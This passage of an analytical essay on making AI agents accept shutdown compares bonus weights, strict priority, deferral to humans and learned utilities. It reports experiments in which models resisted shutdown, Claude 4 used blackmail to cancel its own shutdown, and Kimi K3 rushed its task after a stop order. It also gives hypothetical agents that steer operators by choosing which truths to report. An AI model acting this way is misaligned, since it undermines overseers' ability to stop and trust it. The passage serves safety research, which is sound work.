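| Low impact | Loses points for changing the expected results for a set of other goals | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 41 |
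| Task | The value of the ordinary work | −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

The low-impact score is meant to discourage irreversible actions, which tend to affect many goals at once. The number B limits how good or bad the task result can be, and this is what allows finite weights to work. The weights must decrease from top to bottom and meet three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B × α₅

α₄ > 2B × α₅ / |c_min|

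Here c_min is a negative low-impact score. Suppose B is 10 and the only possible low-impact scores are 0 and −0.5. Then α₁ = 73, α₃ = 42 and α₄ = 41 satisfy all three conditions. The first requires α₁ to exceed 42 + 20.5 + 10 = 72.5, the second requires α₃ to exceed 20.5 + 10 = 30.5, and the third requires α₄ to exceed 20/0.5 = 40.

By Theorem 1, the best policy under these conditions always waits for the human, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact on the other goals. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. The proof improves a policy one step at a time, each time comparing the lowest total the agent could get after the change with the highest it could have had before.

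| Change | Lowest total after | Highest total before |
|---|---|---|
| Waits instead of acting or turning itself off | 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20 | −73 + 42 + 10 = −21 |
| Tells the truth instead of lying | 73 + 42 − 41 − 10 = 64 | 73 − 42 + 10 = 41 |
| Has no impact instead of −0.5 | 73 + 42 − 10 = 105 | 73 + 42 − 20.5 + 10 = 104.5 |

Each change is an improvement even in the worst case, so a policy that leaves one out can't be optimal. The proof doesn't need a separate comparison for switch access, because waiting never disables the switch.

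The proof works only if c_min is the negative low-impact score closest to 0, although Nayebi's description of it as the "smallest negative value" sounds like the worst score. If a score of −0.01 is also possible, then with α₄ = 41 it lowers the agent's total by only 0.41, and the agent will accept the impact for any task gain above that. To prevent this, α₄ would have to exceed 20/0.01 = 2,000. Weights of 3,013, 2,003, 2,002, 2,001 and 1 would meet all the conditions.

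A weighted sum can therefore imitate strict priority if the task score has a limited range and any change in the safety score is at least some minimum size. Compliance with a shutdown order meets the second requirement, because the agent either complies or doesn't. But impact on the world comes in degrees, so the minimum could be tiny, and the weights would have to be correspondingly large.

### Waiting for a human instead of reading an instruction

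Unlike the compliance bonus, Nayebi's deference score doesn't refer to an instruction. The agent gets 1 for waiting and −1 for turning itself off, even if somebody has already asked it to shut down. This causes no trouble in the one-round game, because the human gives the order only after the agent has waited, and the off-switch then shuts the agent down.

The resulting agent doesn't shut itself down or act without permission, so someone has to be there to give it. If the operator says "keep running" at nine o'clock and goes to a meeting, an agent with a compliance bonus can continue working, while an agent with the deference score waits for the operator to approve its next action.

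Theorem 1 also allows the agent to influence the human's decision by choosing which truths to report. Once the agent is waiting, telling the truth and avoiding impact, it chooses the true message with the highest expected task value, given how the human is likely to respond. Suppose the database agent could truthfully report either that half the records have moved without loss or that three unexplained errors have appeared in the log. The operator would let it continue 90% of the time after the first report and 50% of the time after the second. If continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, reporting the successful transfers has an expected value of 9.2 and reporting the errors has an expected value of 6, so the agent reports the transfers and doesn't mention the errors.

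Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact score to deal with this. But that score can also give the agent a reason to seek a refusal, because Nayebi defines it using the agent's beliefs after the human has replied, so it includes the effects of an action the human has approved. Suppose moving the records has a low-impact score of −0.5, and a refusal has no impact. With the weights above, approval is worth 10 − 20.5 = −10.5 and a refusal is worth 2. The agent now reports the errors, because this makes the operator more likely to stop it. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the agent can always send a true message that leads to no impact.

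### Limiting the task or giving up the axiom

Setting a limit B on the task value doesn't by itself solve the problem of growing workloads. With three databases, B has to be 30 instead of 10. If the low-impact score can still be only 0 or −0.5, then α₄ must exceed 120, and the smallest whole-number weights that meet the conditions are 213, 123, 122, 121 and 1. The old weights would fail to keep the agent cautious, because a low-impact score of −0.5 would lower its total by 20.5, while finishing three half-moved databases would raise it by 24.

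To keep the weights fixed, the designer has to stop the task value from growing with the workload, and every way of doing this distorts the agent's work:

- If the designer caps the total at 10, the agent has no reason to start a second database after finishing the first.
- If the designer uses the average value per database, the agent will refuse some useful jobs. Suppose it has finished three databases and could move half of a fourth. Doing so would lower its average from 10 to 8.
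- If the designer uses t/(1 + t), the agent always has some reason to do more, but becomes too cautious about gambles.

A lexicographic utility avoids these distortions because the task value can be as large as is appropriate for the work. Shakerinava and colleagues caution that such utilities suit only goals that nobody should trade off against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler, single reward may be enough if the designer knows the agent's environment and it doesn't change.

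If an agent has a fixed job of known size, a finite bonus for compliance seems the better choice, because it is simpler and, by Proposition 7, ranks outcomes in the same order as giving compliance strict priority. If the agent will take on work its designer can't foresee, strict priority seems safer, because nobody has to guess how large the bonus should be. But the two methods are sure to lead to the same choices only if the agent is certain whether each of its acts complies.

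## Does strict priority for compliance still work under uncertainty?

A large finite bonus and strict priority can lead to different choices when an act only makes compliance more or less likely.

Suppose the operator orders a shutdown while the records are half moved. Stopping at once is certain to comply and leaves the task value at 2. The agent could instead start a fast transfer that finishes the move just before the deadline, for a task value of 10. But there is a chance p that the transfer will then hang and keep the agent running too long. The transfer adds 8 to the task value and lowers the expected bonus by p × γ, so the agent starts it if

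p × γ < 8.

With a bonus of 1,000, the agent accepts a probability p of failing to comply of up to 0.8%. With strict priority, stopping scores [1, 2] and the transfer scores [1 − p, 10], so the agent stops for any p above zero, no matter how much the transfer adds to the task value.

| Priority for compliance | Largest risk accepted for a gain of 8 | Largest risk accepted for a gain of 800 |
|---|---|---|
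| Bonus of 9 | 89% | Disobeys outright |
| Bonus of 1,000 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Bonus of 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
| Strict priority | None | None |

Benavoli and colleagues' paper does not include these figures, and in its model every act settles whether the agent is on or off. A bonus of 9 was enough there, but here it lets the agent take an 89% risk of disobeying. Under uncertainty, γ determines how much risk the agent will accept for a given gain in task value. A designer who would accept one failure in a million for a gain of 8 needs a bonus of 8 million.

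Strict priority does better than a small bonus when the agent doubts that an order is genuine. Suppose a shutdown order may be forged, in which case the operator wants the agent to keep running. Carrying on is again worth 10 and stopping 2. With a bonus of 9, the agent ignores the order unless it is more than 94% sure that the order is genuine. With a bonus of 1,000 it needs to be 50.4% sure, and with strict priority just over 50%. The designer could lower the threshold by making it worse to ignore a genuine order than to obey a forged one.

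### When nothing ties

Under strict priority, the task affects the agent's choice only when its options tie on compliance. Such ties are rare under uncertainty, as they were with a graded score, because the agent compares its chances of complying and almost any action could change those chances slightly. For example, moving records uses memory that the shutdown routine might need, and writing to a disk wears it out. If sitting idle gives a 99.9999% chance of complying and moving the records gives 99.9998%, the agent sits idle.

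The agent may not stay idle, because it can also work on its own shutdown routine. Suppose the routine has a 1% chance of failing, each check halves that chance, and the time each check takes lowers the task value by 0.1. With a bonus of 1,000, the sixth check is worth about 0.16 and the seventh about 0.08, so the agent makes six checks and then moves the records. With strict priority, it keeps checking. Even after 20 checks, when the chance of failure is below one in 100 million, it prefers another check to moving a single record.

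Soares and colleagues had this endless checking in mind when they warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs". Strict priority puts no limit on the checking, whereas a finite bonus does, even if the designer picks a bad limit.

Uncertainty also makes the steering problem worse. In the log example, rewriting the entry and leaving it alone were equal on compliance, so the agent chose between them by task value. Suppose instead that the agent fails to carry out one shutdown order in a million, but never fails to keep running when told to. Rewriting the log makes a shutdown order less likely, so it slightly raises the agent's chance of complying with whatever order arrives. An agent that gives compliance strict priority would now give up any amount of task value to rewrite the log. If compliance instead earns a bonus of 1,000, this extra motive adds only 0.0004 to the value of rewriting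 the log.

### Ignoring very small risks

Moral philosophers have met the same difficulty. Some people hold that nobody should take an innocent life to spare others mild headaches, no matter how many. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that under risk, such theories may become irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) distinguishes two problems. The first is that if a death counts as infinitely bad, every act that might cause one is equally bad, however small the risk. Lists solve this problem, much as they did for an infinite bonus.

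The other problem remains. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one in 10 million chance of killing somebody. With lists, that chance rules out the drive, however many headaches it would cure. The database agent refuses to move records for the same reason.

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) defends lexical priority by letting people disregard risks below some threshold. Smith turns this idea into a rule under which an agent first drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and compares the lists as before. If the threshold is one in 5 million, the fatal accident drops out and the drive is permissible. In the same way, if an agent could ignore very small chances of disobeying, most of its ordinary acts would tie on compliance, and it would go back to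 work.

Lee-Stronach leaves the ignored outcomes out of the description of the problem, whereas Smith keeps them in because new evidence can make them matter again. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and the agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.1%. It therefore ignores the third. If the agent then learns that the first outcome hasn't happened, the probability of the third rises to 1%, which is ten times the threshold. An agent that had deleted the third outcome from its model would still ignore it.

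A designer might try a simpler rule and treat two acts as tied whenever their chances of compliance are close, but this can produce circular preferences. Take three acts, and suppose that differences of up to 0.1 percentage points count as ties:

| Act | Chance of failing to comply | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2 |
| B | 0.08% | 6 |
| C | 0.16% | 10 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B because it treats each pair as tied on compliance and chooses by task value. But it prefers A to C because their difference in compliance is too large to ignore.

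### When small risks add up

A deeper problem with thresholds is that their verdicts can depend on how outcomes are counted. Smith illustrates this with a pile of 10 million pills that look alike, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. Someone picks a pill at random for a friend with a headache. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, which is above the threshold of one in 5 million, so handing over the pill is wrong. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of only one in 10 million, so all ten are ignored and handing over the pill is fine.

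The obvious repairs don't work. Grouping equally bad outcomes gives the right answer here, but it fails if the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on. Those outcomes aren't equally bad, so they count separately and all drop out, and the rule permits the more dangerous act. Describing outcomes as finely as possible also fails. Each harmless pill also has a probability of one in 10 million, so every outcome drops out and the rule gives no answer.

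A shutdown can likewise fail in many ways. Suppose ten different faults could each keep the agent running with a probability of one in 10 million. Whether the agent may ignore them depends on whether its model lists them separately or as a single combined fault.

Risks also add up over time. Suppose the agent ignores any risk below one in a million, and each act has a one in two million chance of permanently breaking its off-switch. An agent that acts 10,000 times a day has about an 84% chance of breaking the switch within a year, even though the risk from each act is below the threshold. The designer could apply the threshold to a whole year's plan instead. But the agent would still ignore any risk below the threshold, so it might accept a risk just under it for a tiny improvement in its work.

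According to Smith, Lee-Stronach proposes judging each outcome by comparing its probability with that of the most likely one. The most likely outcome is then never discarded, so the rule always gives an answer. But describing the outcomes in more detail can still change that answer.

Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how *abnormal* they are, meaning how much explanation they would need if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need explaining, perhaps by brake failure or someone running into the road. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some needs no special explanation, even if we specify *which* poisoned pill was picked. Dividing an outcome into smaller ones therefore can't make them all abnormal. Smith proves that every act always has at least one outcome that isn't ignored, and that beyond a certain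 level of detail, dividing outcomes further doesn't change the verdict. Probabilities still determine the expected utilities of the outcomes that remain.

This might suit some shutdown failures. If the agent hands its shutdown routine to a randomly chosen server, and knows that one server in a million ignores the command, it cannot disregard that possibility. It can disregard a failure that would require several well-tested parts to break at once.

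A drawback of the rule is that how abnormal an outcome is doesn't always match how improbable it is. Smith accepts that the agent must refuse the pills even if only one in a billion is poisoned. An outcome could also be likely but abnormal, and the rule would then permit the agent to ignore it. Smith calls this prospect troubling and suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections to a related version of the theory. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them and sketches ways to modify the theory. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because engineers can estimate how often a part fails but have no comparable way to measure how much explanation a failure would need.

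A large finite bonus avoids these puzzles, because ten risks of one in 10 million lower the expected bonus as much as a single risk of one in a million. That is a strong reason to prefer it when the designer can cap the task value. Without a cap, enough work will still outweigh the bonus.

### Is a shutdown command easier than "do not kill"?

Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority. It might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They think compliance with shutdown is easier to handle because the command is relatively clear, designers can model its consequences, and the systems around the machine can make the transition safe, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

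The shutdown command is relatively easy to interpret because people disagree much less about whether a machine is running than about what it means to be harmless. Backup systems make obeying it less harmful. But neither makes the agent *certain* to obey, and strict priority causes trouble whenever one act has even a slightly better chance of compliance than another. An autopilot could spend the flight testing its off-switch if that made compliance slightly more likely, although the order to stop is clear and a pilot is ready to take over.

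If the command is clear, another possible repair is to score the agent's own response instead of the result. The agent would comply if it issued a halt command within ten seconds of the order. The risk of a cable failing would then not affect the compliance score, so most acts would tie on it and the agent would get on with its work. But the agent would also have no reason to keep the cable working, much as the compensated agent had no reason to build helpers that stop.

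A backup system could cover part of that gap, such as a separate device that cuts the power if the agent is still running after ten seconds. This seems the most promising reading of Benavoli and colleagues' reply, but it gives up part of what strict priority was supposed to provide. Nothing in the agent's first score would stop it from overheating the device if that let it move the records a little faster.

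### When should the agent ask first?

Benavoli and colleagues also let the agent hand a decision to the human. They start from the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot has an idea for improving on the status quo. It can carry out the idea, do nothing, or defer, in which case the human either approves the idea or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but has to estimate what that is from the human's past choices.

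Two things can go wrong. The robot may be uncertain what the human wants, and the human may choose the worse option by mistake. In the model, a random error affects how the human sees each option, so mistakes are most likely when the options are close in value. Proposition 1 covers the four combinations:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot is certain what the human wants** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
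| **Robot is uncertain** | Deferring is always best, or tied for best | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the human errs |

In a simplified example, the database agent is considering deleting the old database. It thinks the operator is equally likely to want it deleted or to still need it. Deleting it is worth 10 in the first case and −6 in the second. Leaving the database alone is worth 0.

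Deleting the database without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. An operator who never errs would approve the deletion only if it was worth 10, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the operator gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is worth 3.4, which is still better than 2. At 40%, asking is worth 1.8, so the agent deletes it without asking.

If the agent is *certain* that the deletion is worth 10, asking a perfect operator is also worth 10, because the operator will say yes. Asking an operator who errs 20% of the time is worth only 8. The agent has nothing to learn from the answer, so asking can't raise the expected value, and it lowers it if the operator might err.

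Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot supervised by fallible people must represent its own uncertainty. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of what the human wanted never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they used rough approximations. A penalty for sending messages makes deferring less attractive, and a robot that is certain will then never defer, even to a human who never errs.

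To extend these results to shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues assume that human error affects only the second number in the list, the task value. They argue that the choice between on and off is simple enough for people to get right. Asking and acting without asking then tie on compliance, so the agent chooses between them by task value, as before.

Strict priority depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the operator has told the database agent to keep running, and there is a one in a million chance that the operator, if asked a question, will press the shutdown button by mistake. Deleting the old database without asking scores [1, 2], while asking scores [0.999999, 5]. The agent never asks, however much the operator's answer would improve the result. If compliance instead earns a bonus of 1,000, the possible mistake lowers the value of asking by only 0.001, so the agent asks.

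### Doubts about deferring

Benavoli and colleagues answer several objections to the off-switch game, most of them from the philosopher Sven Neth. They accept some and say their version of the game already allows for them. For example, people may be mistaken about what they prefer, and their choices may violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Another objection is that a robot may not know enough to assign exact probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that it can use ordinary probabilities to learn about incomplete preferences. Exact updating on new evidence can also take too much computation to be practical, but their simulations suggest that approximations are good enough to make a robot defer.

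People might also lie to the robot. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a single person has no reason to lie to a robot that is trying to give them what they want, but they expect deception to become possible when there are several people and several machines.

Benavoli and colleagues have no full answer to the objection that a robot may not update its beliefs in the standard way when it learns about human preferences, or may decide not to update them at all. The objection threatens the central argument, because asking is valuable to the robot only if it expects to use the answer well. They call the objection important and the issue open.

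Garber and colleagues raise a different doubt, which Benavoli and colleagues also leave for future work. The guarantees fail when the human and the robot want the same things but hold different beliefs about the world. Suppose the operator and the database agent both care only about the records, but the operator thinks the move has a 10% chance of wrecking the database and the agent thinks the chance is 1%. With the earlier values, carrying on is worth −1.72 by the operator's estimate and about 8.1 by the agent's, and stopping is worth 2. The agent expects the operator to say no if asked whether to carry on. That answer is reasonable given the operator's beliefs, but to the agent it looks like a mistake that would lower the expected value from about 8.1 to 2.

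Strict priority would make the agent obey an order to stop, whatever it believed about the risk. But until the operator gives that order, carrying on is as compliant as asking, so the agent carries on without asking.

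## Can a layered utility be learned or built into a trained system?

Developers usually show people pairs of a language model's answers, ask which one they prefer, and train a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, without writing out a utility function for it. Benavoli and colleagues doubt that this process would teach a system the utility with the compliance bonus, even if the people making the comparisons were perfectly rational.

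### Ten comparisons

The value of being on or off depends on the current instruction, so a learner can discover the bonus only if the data include that instruction. In an example that is not from the paper, the data omit it. The database agent's operator compares two outcomes ten times. The records are half moved in both, and the operator always prefers the outcome that matches the instruction they gave.

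| Comparisons | Instruction at the time | Preferred outcome | Rejected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Keep running | On, half moved | Off, half moved |
| 8 to 10 | Shut down | Off, half moved | On, half moved |

Suppose the data leave out the second column. The learner gets the same pair ten times, with "on" winning seven times and "off" three times. A common method assumes that if one option is worth d more than another, people choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This equals 70% when d is about 0.85, so the learner values being on about 0.85 more than being off. Ten thousand comparisons in the same proportions would give the same answer. The learner treats the three choices of "off" as errors, even though the operator made no mistakes.

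The resulting agent stays on when the operator tells it to shut down, unless shutting down would improve the task result by more than 0.85. It fails D1, which forbids blocking a shutdown. If seven of the ten comparisons had followed shutdown orders, the agent would prefer to be off and would fail D2 by shutting itself down when told to keep running.

In this example the agent doesn't fully meet either demand, although Benavoli and colleagues write that the majority determines which of the two it meets. Suppose other comparisons have taught it the usual task values of 2 and 10. A majority of seven to three adds only 0.85 for obeying. If the agent is stuck and the operator tells it to keep running, staying on is worth 2.85 and letting an engineer finish the move is worth 10, so it shuts down. A fixed value has to exceed 8 to ensure that the agent obeys even one instruction.

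Suppose the data do include the instruction. All ten comparisons involve half-moved records, so a bonus of 1 produces the same ten rankings as a bonus of 9. With a bonus of 1, the agent obeys a shutdown order when doing so doesn't affect the move. But if it can finish the move by ignoring the order, it does, because finishing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 3. A flexible learner, such as a neural network, might also learn to value obedience only when the records are half moved. Benavoli and colleagues describe this as having too few examples to learn that the bonus depends on the instruction but not on the task.

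Two more comparisons would be enough if the designer told the learner that the bonus is the same for every task result. One would show that the operator prefers "off, half moved" to "on, fully moved" after a shutdown order. The other would show that they prefer "on, half moved" to "off, fully moved" after an order to keep running. Without the assumption that the bonus is constant, an agent with 100 possible task results has 10,000 combinations to learn for each instruction.

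These comparisons may also be the hardest for people to make, because they require weighing control over the agent against finished work. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually make people choose between two answers, even if those people consider the answers incomparable. They model a person who has two goals and no settled view of how much each matters. Each time this person has to choose, they weight the goals slightly differently, so they sometimes reverse their choice. These reversals are most common when the goals conflict.

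A learner will mistake these reversals for errors. An agent that is certain what people want never defers to a person who makes errors, according to the earlier result about deferring. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" provably removes this problem.

### Setting the top layer by hand

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers set the bonus themselves and learn only the task value from people's choices. For the database agent, the designer would set the bonus at 9 and use the data only to learn that fully moved records are worth 8 more than half-moved ones.

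This protects obedience from most mistakes in the learned part, but not all. If the learned task value gave an unfamiliar result a score of 25, a bonus of 9 would be too small. A list would still work, since its first entries are compared first and [1, 2] therefore ranks above [0, 25].

If an agent calculates the utility of its options before choosing one, the designer can write this layer into the calculation as a bonus for obedience. A language model trained in the usual way doesn't use its reward model when it acts, so a bonus written into the reward model affects only training. Training would then reward obedience, but the finished model may have learned something else that earned the same rewards.

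### What Nayebi guarantees for learned scores

Nayebi also fixes the structure by hand, using the five weighted scores described earlier, but lets the system learn the scores. Theorem 2 covers a single round and makes two assumptions about errors:

- In every possible history, the learned total is within ε_model of the true total.
- The agent's policy earns an expected true total within ε_ctrl of the best possible.

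The agent fails if it acts or turns itself off instead of waiting for the human, tells a lie, or has an impact on the other goals. The probability of failure is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4 × ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The three margins are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B × α₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B × α₅

Δ₃ = |c_min| × α₄ − 2B × α₅.

As before, B limits the task value and c_min is the negative low-impact score closest to 0. Each margin is the least that the agent gains by correcting one kind of failure. If the agent fails to wait with probability P, waiting instead would raise its expected total by at least P × Δ₁. A near-optimal policy has little left to gain, so P must be small.

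With the earlier weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, the margins are 1, 23 and 0.5, and the second bracket is about 3.04. A combined error of 0.1 therefore allows a failure probability of up to 30%. Weights of 771, 442, 441, 440 and 1 would widen the margins to 200, 422 and 200, which would lower that limit to 0.12% for the same error.

Larger weights also magnify errors in the scores. Suppose the learned low-impact score can be wrong by 0.01. With a weight of 440, this error changes the total by 4.4 and raises the bound to about 22%. With an error this size, no choice of weights can bring the bound below 8%, because the error in the total grows in proportion to α₄, while Δ₃ is always less than half of α₄.

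Nayebi's abstract describes scores learned to a small *mean-squared* error, but the theorem's first assumption limits the *largest* error. A score that is wrong by 10 in one case in a million and exact in the rest has a mean-squared error of only 0.0001, and an agent that searches for high scores may find that case. Nayebi suggests measuring the scores in language models by, for example, the probability that the model stops when told to, or its accuracy on factual questions. Such tests estimate average performance, so they can't establish a limit on the largest error.

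Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, with each round counting for d times as much as the one before. An agent might now misbehave because of what this makes possible later, so each margin must exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B × α₅) × d/(1 − d).

Only an agent that cares very little about the future can meet this condition. Nayebi suggests in an appendix that suitable weights exist if d is below 1/3 when c_min is −1. That limit seems too high. The four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄, while Δ₃ is less than α₄, so d has to be below 1/9. For larger values of d, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards. But if d is at least 1/2, using the same cap in every round doesn't help, because it limits the gain from behaving well now as much as it limits each later reward.

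A small d weakens the bound as well, since the theorem multiplies it by

1 + 1/d + 1/d² + ... + 1/d^(T − 1).

With d = 0.1 and ten rounds, this is about 1.1 billion. A failure in the tenth round lowers the agent's total by only a billionth as much as one in the first, so a policy very close to the best possible can still fail in that round. The theorem shows that small errors don't necessarily ruin the design, but its guarantee is weak for an agent that plans ahead.

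Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these safety conditions. Such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable, by testing an agent built to misbehave exactly when some other program finishes running. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Does training carry over to new situations?

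Thornley worries that a trained aversion to interfering with the shutdown button may be too narrow or too weak. These possible flaws resemble the gaps in the ten comparisons.

Penalising more methods of interference might not help. There seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating a button, so the agent could learn each forbidden method separately. A patient agent may also give up a lot of work to find a method that its trainers missed.

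Krakovna and Kramar make a more general argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). As Thorstad reconstructs it, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. The agent then meets a new situation where it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the rewards for these two states turns any reward function that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. Both functions fit the training equally well, because neither state appeared in it. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the less likely it is to have learned to favour shutdown.

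Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Today's models learn concepts, such as theft, that apply to new cases, and they could likewise learn that they should obey shutdown requests.

This is a good objection to treating every reward function as equally likely, but it doesn't show whether a particular system has learned the broad concept or a narrow one. Thorstad accepts that training should include plenty of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

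### Experiments on 2025 models

In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, described earlier, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 72% of the time when the user's message told it to allow this. Thorstad reports that the rate was 67% when the researchers clarified that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when they wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

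The position of the instruction to allow shutdown also mattered. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take precedence over the user's. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt. That is the reverse of the order in the lexicographic list they suggest for language models.

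According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter prompting mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Thorstad reports 2%, and the position of the instruction may explain the large difference.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, the Google DeepMind researchers whose reply Thorstad discusses, attributed the resistance to unclear instructions. The models had instructions both to solve the problems and to allow shutdown, and it may have been unclear which took priority. That would explain why clearer instructions ended the resistance.

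A small replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, supports this explanation. With the original instruction in its system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Schlatter and colleagues' larger experiment. With instructions modelled on the DeepMind ones, it resisted in none of 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

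Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that models would resist shutdown during a catastrophe:

1. The task involved no catastrophe, or even any significant harm.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. Most of the resistance that survived an instruction to comply came from one model, Grok 4.
4. Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the models that the DeepMind researchers tested.

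The fourth reason is strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive, but weaker evidence that people could stop these models in practice, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to explain which instruction takes priority.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat was steering because it was meant to change the supervisor's decision.

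### Tests on current models

Biyani and colleagues also tested shutdown requests written as plain text, with no signature for the models to check. The table compares the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column gives the results for the planted requests described earlier, which a model should have ignored.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, plain text | Obeyed a planted request |
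|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, models that rarely ignored genuine requests tended to obey planted ones. An agent that can't tell which instruction is in force has much the same problem as the learner whose data left the instruction out. Whether it leans towards stopping or carrying on, it will sometimes be wrong. Fable 5 always complied on these tasks when it could check the signature, which suggests that doubt about who was asking caused most of its 23% failure rate with plain text.

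In recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain every failure. In about a quarter of all the non-compliant responses in these sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Some models treated an order to stop as a reason to hurry. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

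The wording of the message still affects whether models stop. In the developer sessions, models failed to comply with a plain order to stop in 2.7% of cases, and Qwen failed in 18.2%. When the message instead told them that someone had cancelled the task and nobody would use their changes, the overall rate was 0.3%. An agent that weighs compliance against its work would be expected to behave this way, since a cancelled task gives it little reason to continue. But the models may also have found the cancellation message more believable.

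*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of obedience in twelve models, using imaginary marshmallows. In one game, a model could take one marshmallow now or get two by waiting fifteen rounds, and the user ordered it to take one now. In the other, it could start collecting one marshmallow per round or get only three by waiting until the end, and the user ordered it to wait. The researchers treat obedience in the first game as a sign that people can exploit the model, and in the second as a sign that people can stop it.

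Seven models mostly obeyed in both games. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly disobeyed in both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take a marshmallow but obeyed the order to wait, so the researchers classify them as stoppable without being exploitable. Opus 4.6 obeyed the order to wait in one of 20 trials and Opus 4.7 obeyed in all 20, so this behaviour can change greatly between releases.

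### What behaviour reveals about a utility function

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 got the best results in the marshmallow games by waiting in every trial of both games. A model that always waited, whatever the rewards or instructions, would have got the same scores, so the tests can't distinguish a model that accepts being stopped from one that just prefers waiting.

Disobedience can be equally hard to interpret. In 13 of Bühler and colleagues' 20 trials with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model waited through fourteen rounds as ordered, then took a marshmallow in the last round because it treated the wait as over, which looked like disobedience. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that Biyani and colleagues could classify from their developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the command for postponing shutdown.

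It is also hard to infer utilities from percentages. Under the choice rule from the ten comparisons, Grok 4's 72% resistance means resisting was worth about 0.9 more to it than complying. Its 2% resistance under the strongest wording means complying was worth about 3.9 more. The maths problems were the same both times, but we can't tell from the percentages whether the wording changed how much the model valued compliance or only its understanding of what the user wanted.

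If a model knows that a shutdown order is genuine, understands it, and keeps working to finish its task, then it isn't giving compliance strict priority in that situation. We can conclude much less when a model obeys. If it obeys whenever disobedience would gain it at most 8, its bonus for compliance could be 9 or a million, and the difference would appear only when it had more to gain.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 or higher for the two sets of standard tasks. It was 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. This makes it less likely that the low failure rates in the developer sessions were due to models recognising a test.

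Biyani and colleagues' models were all pursuing tasks that someone had just given them. The researchers warn that a model might resist more if it were pursuing a harmful goal it had acquired in training, and they suggest testing models deliberately trained to have such goals.
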